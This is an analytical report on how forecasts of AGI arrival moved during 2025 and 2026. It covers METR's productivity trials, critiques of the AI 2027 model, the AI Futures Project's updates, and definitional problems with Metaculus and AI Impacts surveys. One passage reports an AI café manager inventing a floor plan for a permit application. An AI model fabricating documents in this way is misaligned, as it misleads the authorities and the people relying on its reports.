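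The passage of time alone would explain part of each reduction. If Greenblatt had assumed a constant yearly chance, seven months of waiting would have lowered the 25% to about 22% and the 50% to about 47%. The disappointment of 2025 thus removed much of the probability he gave to the next few years but barely changed his view of the early 2030s. He saw an argument for raising the later figure, since another year of progress on trend made it less likely that progress had peaked soon after GPT-4.

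A reader objected that Greenblatt might be inferring too much from one product, because OpenAI may have cared more about making GPT-5 cheap to run than about making it impressive. This objection weakens his inference that OpenAI expected little from further pretraining. It matters less for the doubling times, which he took from a year of releases by several companies. Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Greenblatt after talking to him, and moved his own median to the end of 2029.

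### METR's trial with experienced developers

A month before GPT-5's release, METR published a result that almost nobody had predicted. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helped 16 programmers with their ordinary work maintaining large open-source projects. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average.

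Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. Some earlier researchers had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, both of which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having the programmers define every task before the coin flip.

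Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economics specialists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings suggested some reasons for the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge that comes from years on a project. Becker and colleagues said AI could still save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code, where the programmer has less of an advantage.

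The estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. In a note on its communications, METR (2025) said a more robust lesson was that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown (METR, 2026). These figures probably understate the benefit, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

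A slowdown among 16 programmers is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, but it mattered to forecasters because many short timelines relied on AI speeding up AI research well before it could replace the researchers, and much of the evidence for that speedup came from programmers' own impressions. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July and gave "downlift", meaning that AI tools reduced productivity instead of raising it, as one of his reasons.

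### Unreliable agents and learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, wrote in June that using language models had lengthened his timelines. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these short, simple tasks.

Patel thought the bigger problem was that the models did not improve with practice. A human editor notices small mistakes and gradually learns what the audience likes. A language model can pick up some of this during a session but loses it when the session ends, and the user can only write longer instructions for next time. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He thought that without a solution, AI would replace less than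 a quarter of white-collar employment, even if companies collected much more training data.

Patel also doubted that agents would soon handle long computer tasks. An agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and the internet has much more text than material on how people use computers. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

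Kokotajlo replied that their only serious disagreement was about learning, which he gave even odds of being solved by the end of 2028. He expected AI to automate programming first and then speed up the research needed to solve the rest. Greenblatt thought that people probably learn at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, which is fairly similar to reinforcement learning. In his view, AI needs too many examples and judges its own work badly, but both weaknesses were already shrinking. If he is right, AI could gradually get better at learning on the job without a new kind of model.

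Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also thought that the industry was promising too much. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others had called 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy told Patel in an interview published on 17 October that this would be the decade of agents. He said that companies could not yet employ agents as they would interns, because agents were not intelligent enough, used computers poorly and could not remember what people told them. He expected these problems to take about ten years to solve, an estimate he said was based on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

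Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that a decade seemed far too long for useful agents, though less so for full AGI. He objected that Karpathy expected the next ten years to resemble the last ten, although investment had grown enormously and AI was already helping to build its successors. He also thought developers had made little effort to imitate learning with better memory and longer inputs. Karpathy's estimate shows an experienced insider's disappointment with the agents of 2025, but it includes no calculation favouring ten years over five.

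Patel developed his argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use particular programs, such as Excel. Patel argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI was not close if they would not. He added that most jobs also involve small tasks specific to one workplace, such as recognising a type of cell on slides prepared in a particular laboratory's way, and that nobody can build a training programme for each of them.

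The companies' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggested. As he partly conceded, teaching a model once to use a common program costs less than having every copy learn it separately, and a company that expects AGI in five years still needs products to sell before then. His point about tasks specific to one workplace is harder to answer. He expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years, and AI that could automate 95% of knowledge work to arrive within a decade or two. In 2026, both he and Karpathy moved their forecasts to much earlier dates.

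### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project had a further reason to change its dates. On 19 June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym published a long attack on the calculations behind *AI 2027*. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, concentrated on the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave this "superexponential" case roughly 40% of their probability. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is:

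*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10*T*

With the team's estimate of 4.5 months for *T*, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it is at the start. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data almost equally well, so the data could not show which was right. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

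Another of titotal's criticisms was about the model's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research. When run backwards, the model implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but one of its forecasters had estimated that AI tools had added only 3% to 30%. The critique also found that the team had shared a chart that did not come from the model, and had described fitting a curve to scores on the RE-Bench research tasks when the forecasters had entered their own dates.

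Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the chart was misleading, dropped one of the arguments for superexponential growth and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He defended using judgement where data were missing and called the model the least bad one available. An updated version, which he had put online shortly before the critique, had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave about a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland at first said that the criticisms would not move his overall median much, then added that they might. The critique had shown that the model was poor evidence for any precise date, but not that an early date was unlikely.

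### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old calculations. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can take over all of a leading AI company's programming. With an AC, the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AC doesn't have to be as fast or as cheap as the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*.

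The model extends METR's time horizon trend to a length the user considers sufficient for an AC. It then adjusts the date for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that longer horizons become easier to double. For the period after the AC, it estimates how quickly AI improves at choosing and interpreting experiments.

To compare the two models fairly, the team used the same milestone, the superhuman coder, and Lifland's middle estimate for every input. The old model gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 without it. The new one gave December 2031, between three and five years later. The team divided the larger gap as follows:

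| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Revised estimates, mostly about the time horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can automate coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Limits on the computing power available for experiments | 1 year |

The two-year item came from correcting the old model. In that model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In practice the easiest improvements come first, so the same effort gradually achieves less. The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research early on. If AI would eventually make research nine times faster, the model made it three times faster by the halfway point. A programming error made this worse. In June, titotal had criticised the same part of the model.

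The old model also left out the limit on experiments, since it included only researchers' labour. AI can write the code for a thousand experiments, but a company still needs enough chips to run them.

Only 0.6 years of the five-year lengthening clearly came from new evidence, because AI models' time horizons at an 80% success rate had grown more slowly than the team expected. Even that figure left out the strong result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% success rate. About 1.4 years came from other revised estimates and slower growth in resources, which reflected both new information and new judgement. The remaining three years came from changes to how the forecasting model worked. The team wrote that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

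The new dates could still easily change. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 inputs in the AI Futures Model and noted that changing just one, which controls whether doublings get easier, could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo did not fully trust the model. He felt that the AC was at most five years away, but he mostly followed the model because he thought his intuition was probably wrong. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates and expected to shorten his forecast within a few months.

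### What the newspapers reported

In January 2026 several newspapers presented the new model as a retreat from a prediction that AI would reach a dangerous level in 2027. AI Futures Project published a correction, which also charted its authors' past forecasts, and named *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, the *Daily Mirror* and *The Washington Post* among those that had made a faulty comparison. They had compared 2027, the year the authors once considered most likely, with a date that the new model produced from middle estimates of its inputs. Both authors' medians were already later than 2027 when the story came out, so part of the apparent delay came from comparing two different kinds of estimate. The *Post* had also compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's new medians.

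The same four newspapers attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's inputs. The site named Lifland, but the team later made Kokotajlo's inputs the default to prevent confusion. The team also accepted some responsibility for the other mistake, because it had not made its old medians or its new most likely years very prominent.

Since April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, treating a forecast that gives only a year as the middle of that year. The nine months that had passed without AGI could explain at most a small part of either change. Both forecasters had lengthened their timelines, but neither had previously been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

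## The return to shorter forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts three times in 2026, in April, August and November. By November, all six of its authors expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. Useful coding agents and faster progress on coding tests explain much of the April change. The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Between April and November, AI solved famous open problems in mathematics, which helped persuade Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued for longer timelines in 2025.

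### Coding agents and revenue

Opinion began to shift back toward shorter timelines in December 2025, when programmers tried Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.5, in its coding agent, Claude Code. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had just finished researching an episode on why timelines had become longer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he recalled that tens of thousands of programmers reported that they could leave an agent alone with a substantial project.

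As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved the problems that sceptics had pointed to in 2025, such as agents' inability to learn on the job. He thought agents had improved because more training had made each step of a task less likely to go wrong. Suppose a project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 13% of projects, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes about 61%. A small, steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden leap to people using the agent.

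Andrej Karpathy's view of AI agents changed within two months. In October he called them "slop" and expected them to take a decade to work properly. In December he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the new tools to alien technology. He gave no new date for AGI, and his comment is compatible with a long wait for agents that can do a whole job, but the intuition behind his ten-year estimate had just proved wrong in programming, the field he knew best.

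Customers were also paying much more for AI. By early February, nine months after its release, Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year at its current rate. Anthropic's total annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, reached $47 billion in May. Wiblin argued that Anthropic was not growing by selling at a loss, since it probably charged more than twice what it cost to answer a prompt. Many forecasters in 2025 had worried that high test scores did not translate into useful work, and revenue is good evidence against the strongest version of that worry. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because programmers can get a lot of value from a tool they still have to direct.

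### The April update

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) moved about a year and a half earlier too. A TED-AI matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work, and the group treats its arrival as the arrival of AGI. It gave four reasons for the change:

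- METR had revised its time horizon tests, and the new version showed a faster trend.
- The group added results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and these continued the fast trend seen since 2024.
- Both forecasters had previously thought that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now thought 4 months and Lifland 4.5.
- Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one.

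Two revisions can roughly account for the whole change in Kokotajlo's forecast. At the start of 2026, his median was almost four years away. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens that wait by about a year, and lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about another six months. Most of the lengthening in the group's model at the end of 2025 had come from changes to the model itself, whereas in April the forecasters were mostly responding to new measurements, although lowering the requirement for an AC was a judgement.

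The group also said that some AI company researchers it respected still expected automated research even sooner, but it gave these claims little weight because many other researchers disagreed.

### The dispute over Mythos

In the spring, forecasters began to argue about whether AI was already speeding up its own development. Much of the argument concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, and its score on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's index combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one number. Scores had risen steadily for two years, but Mythos represented about six months' worth of progress in three months. Anthropic's staff also reported that AI made them about four times as productive.

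If the staff were right, AI might have caused the jump. But Mythos was also rumoured to be about five times larger than Anthropic's earlier models, and a larger model would probably score higher anyway. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed both possibilities and doubted that AI had made the researchers so much faster. He added that a single result should barely change an estimate of the trend.

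The survey was weak evidence as well. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the employees had answered and how long they had spent on it. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had good reason to be suspicious, since the programmers in its own 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

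By July, Anthropic had announced a successor to Mythos Preview, and progress over the intervening two months had returned to the old rate. Wiblin therefore favoured model size as the explanation, but warned that two data points were too few to be sure.

He also thought AI was still poor at messy work. The company Andon Labs had put AI systems in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager arranged electricity and broadband, but it sometimes forgot to order food, invented a floor plan for a permit application, and ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. That loss is weak evidence, because human owners lose money on new cafés too. The mistakes are more revealing because they involved planning and honesty over weeks, which are hard to train with quick automatic feedback.

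Weighing all this, Wiblin shortened his timeline by about a year. He now found it plausible that AI would be able to do all AI research and development in 2028, and thought his change was typical of people who followed the subject closely.

### The August update

By August the AI Futures Project wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates growth in AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group preferred, extrapolates growth in coding uplift.

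Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the method assumes that the extra speed, the uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift is *u* now and would be *U* with an AC, and the extra speed doubles every *D* months, the wait is:

*D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 with an AC, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates put an AC 21 months away, in May 2028.

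The result depends heavily on how much one trusts the engineers' own reports. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which the group adjusted to a doubling time of about 3.5 months because Mythos was ahead of the usual trend. Starting from an uplift of 4 with a 3.5-month doubling time, instead of Kokotajlo's figures, would bring the AC forward to about May 2027. He treated 1.04, the low end of METR's later trial with programmers, as roughly the lowest possible uplift. Starting from 1.04 with his five-month doubling time would delay the AC until the spring of 2030.

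Kokotajlo argued that employees might exaggerate the uplift without distorting the trend, as long as they exaggerated by a similar amount each time. That assumption is reasonable over a few months, but enthusiasm for a new model could easily make the exaggeration grow.

For the revenue method, the group found that the leading company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. It then guessed how much a company with an AC would earn. This guess is hard to check, because revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

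Combining all three methods in the full model and adding their own judgement, the authors gave these forecasts for the AC:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters described their timelines as only slightly shorter, though Kokotajlo's median had moved more than half a year since April. Part of the movement may reflect a change in what they were forecasting, because they now assumed that AI development would go as fast as was technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Their earlier documentation had implied that they allowed for such delays, although some had not.

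Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three methods gave nearly the same date for his inputs. But one person had chosen all the inputs, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland put his median later than the model's partly because he expected it to contain unknown mistakes. He had been right to make the same adjustment with the *AI 2027* model.

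### Famous problems in mathematics

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a flat pattern can be exactly one unit apart. The model tried one approach after another until it succeeded with a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Wiblin was impressed but did not change his timeline, because he already expected AI to be very good at mathematics and was a little surprised that it had not achieved more.

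In August, *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) described a summit at OpenAI whose participants started from the assumption that AI would become robustly superhuman at mathematics. By mid-September, AI had begun to solve the Millennium Prize problems. In 2023, AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had given a median estimate of 27 years until a result of that kind.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier even sceptical computer scientists would have called this the time to panic. He thought that people who had set this test should now accept its result instead of choosing a harder one. His complaint is fair to anyone who had treated Millennium problems as the warning sign, but it does not apply to Wiblin, who had said in advance that he would pay more attention to whether AI could run a café.

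Mathematics suits reinforcement learning better than most work does, because a computer can check a proof. The results are therefore weak evidence about most jobs but stronger evidence about AI research, where a test can often show whether a new training method works. But AI research is harder to automate than mathematics in one respect, because testing an idea may take thousands of chips and several weeks.

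### METR's investigation at Anthropic

A small team from METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

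METR found that Anthropic's models gained points on the company's version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

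The new estimate also weakened Wiblin's explanation of the Mythos jump. Mowshowitz pointed out that the scores of Anthropic's public models could still fit a single jump followed by a return to the old trend. But METR had seen scores for unreleased models too, and with those included, the pace had clearly increased.

The estimate warrants caution. METR studied only one company, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic's models were also approaching the maximum scores on many of the tests, which makes differences between the models harder to measure.

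Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks and algorithmic progress. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, especially on the 80% figure. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

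### Why doubled progress is a large change

Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explained why the result was more dramatic than it sounds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the two main sources of AI progress, more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If algorithms had supplied half of the progress before, for example, they would need to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times.

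Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, the speed of research grows with the square root of labour, so doubling the speed takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed further. Cotra's rough conclusion was that AI must be multiplying the work of Anthropic's researchers by about ten.

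Anthropic's employees informally reported a factor of 12, which agrees with Cotra's estimate. Both numbers are uncertain, because Cotra's depends on the assumed balance between labour and compute, and the employees' is a self-report.

A tenfold increase would also mean that progress had far outpaced the August forecasts. Kokotajlo had estimated that AI was only doubling the speed of coding and that an AC would increase it twentyfold. Research involves more than coding, but AI would normally speed up coding at least as much as the rest of the work. If so, the coding speedup would need to double only about once more to reach Kokotajlo's AC level.

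### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All six authors thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the earlier dates.

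They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The number is consistent with METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

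When something so unlikely appears to happen, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that their model was wrong, although they could not say with confidence why. They then estimated the SAR date in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival of an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
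| Extend the speed-ups reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research as models improve | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods are less independent than the table suggests, because several use Anthropic's own data or METR's estimate. The February date is particularly fragile. Fewer than one in 25 runs of Kokotajlo's version of the model had produced a speed-up of 1.7 times, and those were the runs in which AI advanced fastest. If METR's estimate is somewhat too high, this method discards most of the realistic runs. The date also moved later when the runs had to match a smaller speed-up, of 1.2 times, in May.

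The changes since the start of the year were nevertheless very large:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row understates the change because it is for a more demanding milestone. In August, Kokotajlo had given an SAR even odds of arriving before 2029. Lifland had expected even the AC to take until 2030, so his forecast moved by at least two years in three months.

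### Patel's change of mind and the remaining doubts

Patel announced his new forecast on 13 November. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI was at most a couple of years, and possibly only months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind over about three months, after debating the question and watching AI's progress in mathematics and other subjects where answers are easy to check. He also cited METR's finding at Anthropic.

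Patel still argued that AI's inability to learn on the job makes it less useful. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he called it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he now expected AI to automate AI research first, and the resulting progress to produce systems that could do everything else. Kokotajlo had made much the same argument to him in June 2025.

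Mowshowitz thought people were right to shorten their forecasts but should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration publicly. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He warned that small errors in measuring an accelerating trend can greatly change the predicted date.

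The shift was not universal, and some expert panels still give mid-century dates for comparable milestones. Metaculus' median of about 2030 or 2031 for its harder AGI question dates from early 2025, so it does not reflect its users' reactions to the events of 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, but he agreed with Kokotajlo that even a 20% chance called for a serious plan.

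## How changing definitions, questions and participants distort the trend

A group's forecast can move even if nobody in it changes their mind, because the milestone changes, analysts combine the answers differently, or different people take part. All three happened between 2020 and 2026, and they affected some of the most widely quoted figures.

### The two Metaculus questions

Journalists and analysts often quote a single Metaculus forecast for AGI, but the site has two main questions on the subject. In October 2025, the forecast was August 2027 for one and October 2033 for the other. The names add to the confusion, because the web address of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) still contains the words "artificial general intelligence", probably from an earlier title.

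The table compares the criteria. Its right-hand column follows the wording of Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a play-money market that copies the harder question.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 18 January 2020 | 23 August 2020 |
| Conversation | Pass a fairly easy Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose the machine |
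| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on a pronoun test and reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | Score at least 75% in every subject on the MMLU exam, and 90% on average |
| Programming | No requirement | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a collection called APPS at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions |

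Both questions require a single system, so four specialised programs bundled together would not qualify. The harder question resolves if somebody demonstrates such a system, its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it does.

A system could pass every test in the right-hand column and still be unable to replace most workers. The longest test lasts two hours, while many jobs involve projects that take months. The system has to hold the conversation and build the model car successfully only once, so it need not be reliable, and its running costs are not capped. HLMI, by contrast, requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the criteria omit long independent work and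 original scientific insight.

According to the same review, the question is too strict in another respect, because an AI that could do every job done at a computer would not count if it could not control a robot well enough to build the car. The forecast date therefore depends partly on robotics, and it could move by years even if people's expectations of AI in offices and laboratories stayed the same.

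### From fifty years to five

People often summarize the whole period by saying that the Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from 50 years away to five. 80,000 Hours says this drop took four years, and calls the starting figure a mean in a caption but a median in the text. It is almost certainly a median, because Metaculus publishes the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones.

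The claim refers to the harder question. Its end point is roughly right, since the forecast reached a low of about six years in early 2025.

The starting point of 50 years is harder to confirm. It also appears in a chart in *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), a report by the investment firm ARK Invest. The chart gives the expected wait as 80 years before GPT-3, 50 around GPT-3's announcement, and then 34, 18 and 8. ARK says in a footnote that it derived some of these points from forecasts for "a weaker benchmark". It must have done so for the first point, because the harder question did not exist before GPT-3. Forecasters then expected weakly general AI in only about 30 years, so ARK must have scaled that number up considerably. The 50 may be derived too, because OpenAI announced GPT-3 three months before the harder question opened. It is unclear whether 80,000 Hours took its figure from ARK.

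The last three points on ARK's chart are more reliable because they fit other records of the harder question, including The Decoder's report that the forecast moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in the year to spring 2023. That shortening of about 26 years on a single question is much better documented than the fall from 50 years to five.

Even if the 50-year figure is correct, describing the change as a drop from 50 years to five makes it look slightly larger than it was. Fifty years from 2020 is 2070, and five years from 2025 is 2030, so the forecast date moved 40 years earlier. The other five years of the reduction are the time that passed between the two forecasts.

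Later retellings have introduced further errors. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecasts on both Metaculus questions fell from 50 years away to five, but the forecast for weakly general AI started at about 30 years away and was less than two years away by July 2025. In its summary, The Decoder reports that the date for weakly general AI moved about 25 years earlier in the year to spring 2023. According to the figures in the same article, it moved about 17 years in that time and about 25 years since early 2020.

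### Tasks and occupations

The AI Impacts surveys kept the same definitions from year to year but produced very different dates for two nearly identical events. In 2023, the combined date for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, was 69 years earlier than the date for full automation of labor (FAOL), which is defined by occupations. In the raw answers, when asked for the chance within 20 years, the median respondent gave 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

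Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference cannot explain much of the gap, because to go from 30% to 2% for this reason alone, a respondent would have to think that disruption had about a 93% chance of preventing automation that would otherwise have happened.

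The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Just before giving a date for FAOL, people had to name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may have led them to give a later date for all occupations together. Many of the AI researchers named work close to their own. Computer and mathematical work was the largest category, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56.

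Respondents may also have misread the question. Some may have thought that "occupations" included physical work and "tasks" did not. Others may have thought that employers would have to adopt the machines, although the instructions said to consider only feasibility. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people continuing to work as priests, but the instructions also said to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human.

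None of these explanations accounts for the shortening between 2022 and 2023, but they make it hard to say when researchers expect AI to replace human labour.

### What the method of combining answers changes

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers to test how much the result depended on the statistical method. AI Impacts had fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers.

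A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot match all three of a respondent's answers. Some fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, but the combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits had been acceptable.

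How the curves were combined mattered much more. Strong doubt has little effect on the averages that AI Impacts used. If two people give 1% and 10%, the average is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%. Adamczewski used the median probability for each year. In the early years, the median is usually lower than the average, because a minority who expect AI soon pull the average up. In later years it is higher, because a minority of firm sceptics pull the average down.

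He also treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooled the answers, giving each wording equal weight.

| Version of the 2023 forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The middle row differs slightly from the published FAOL date of 2116 because it comes from Adamczewski's recalculation.

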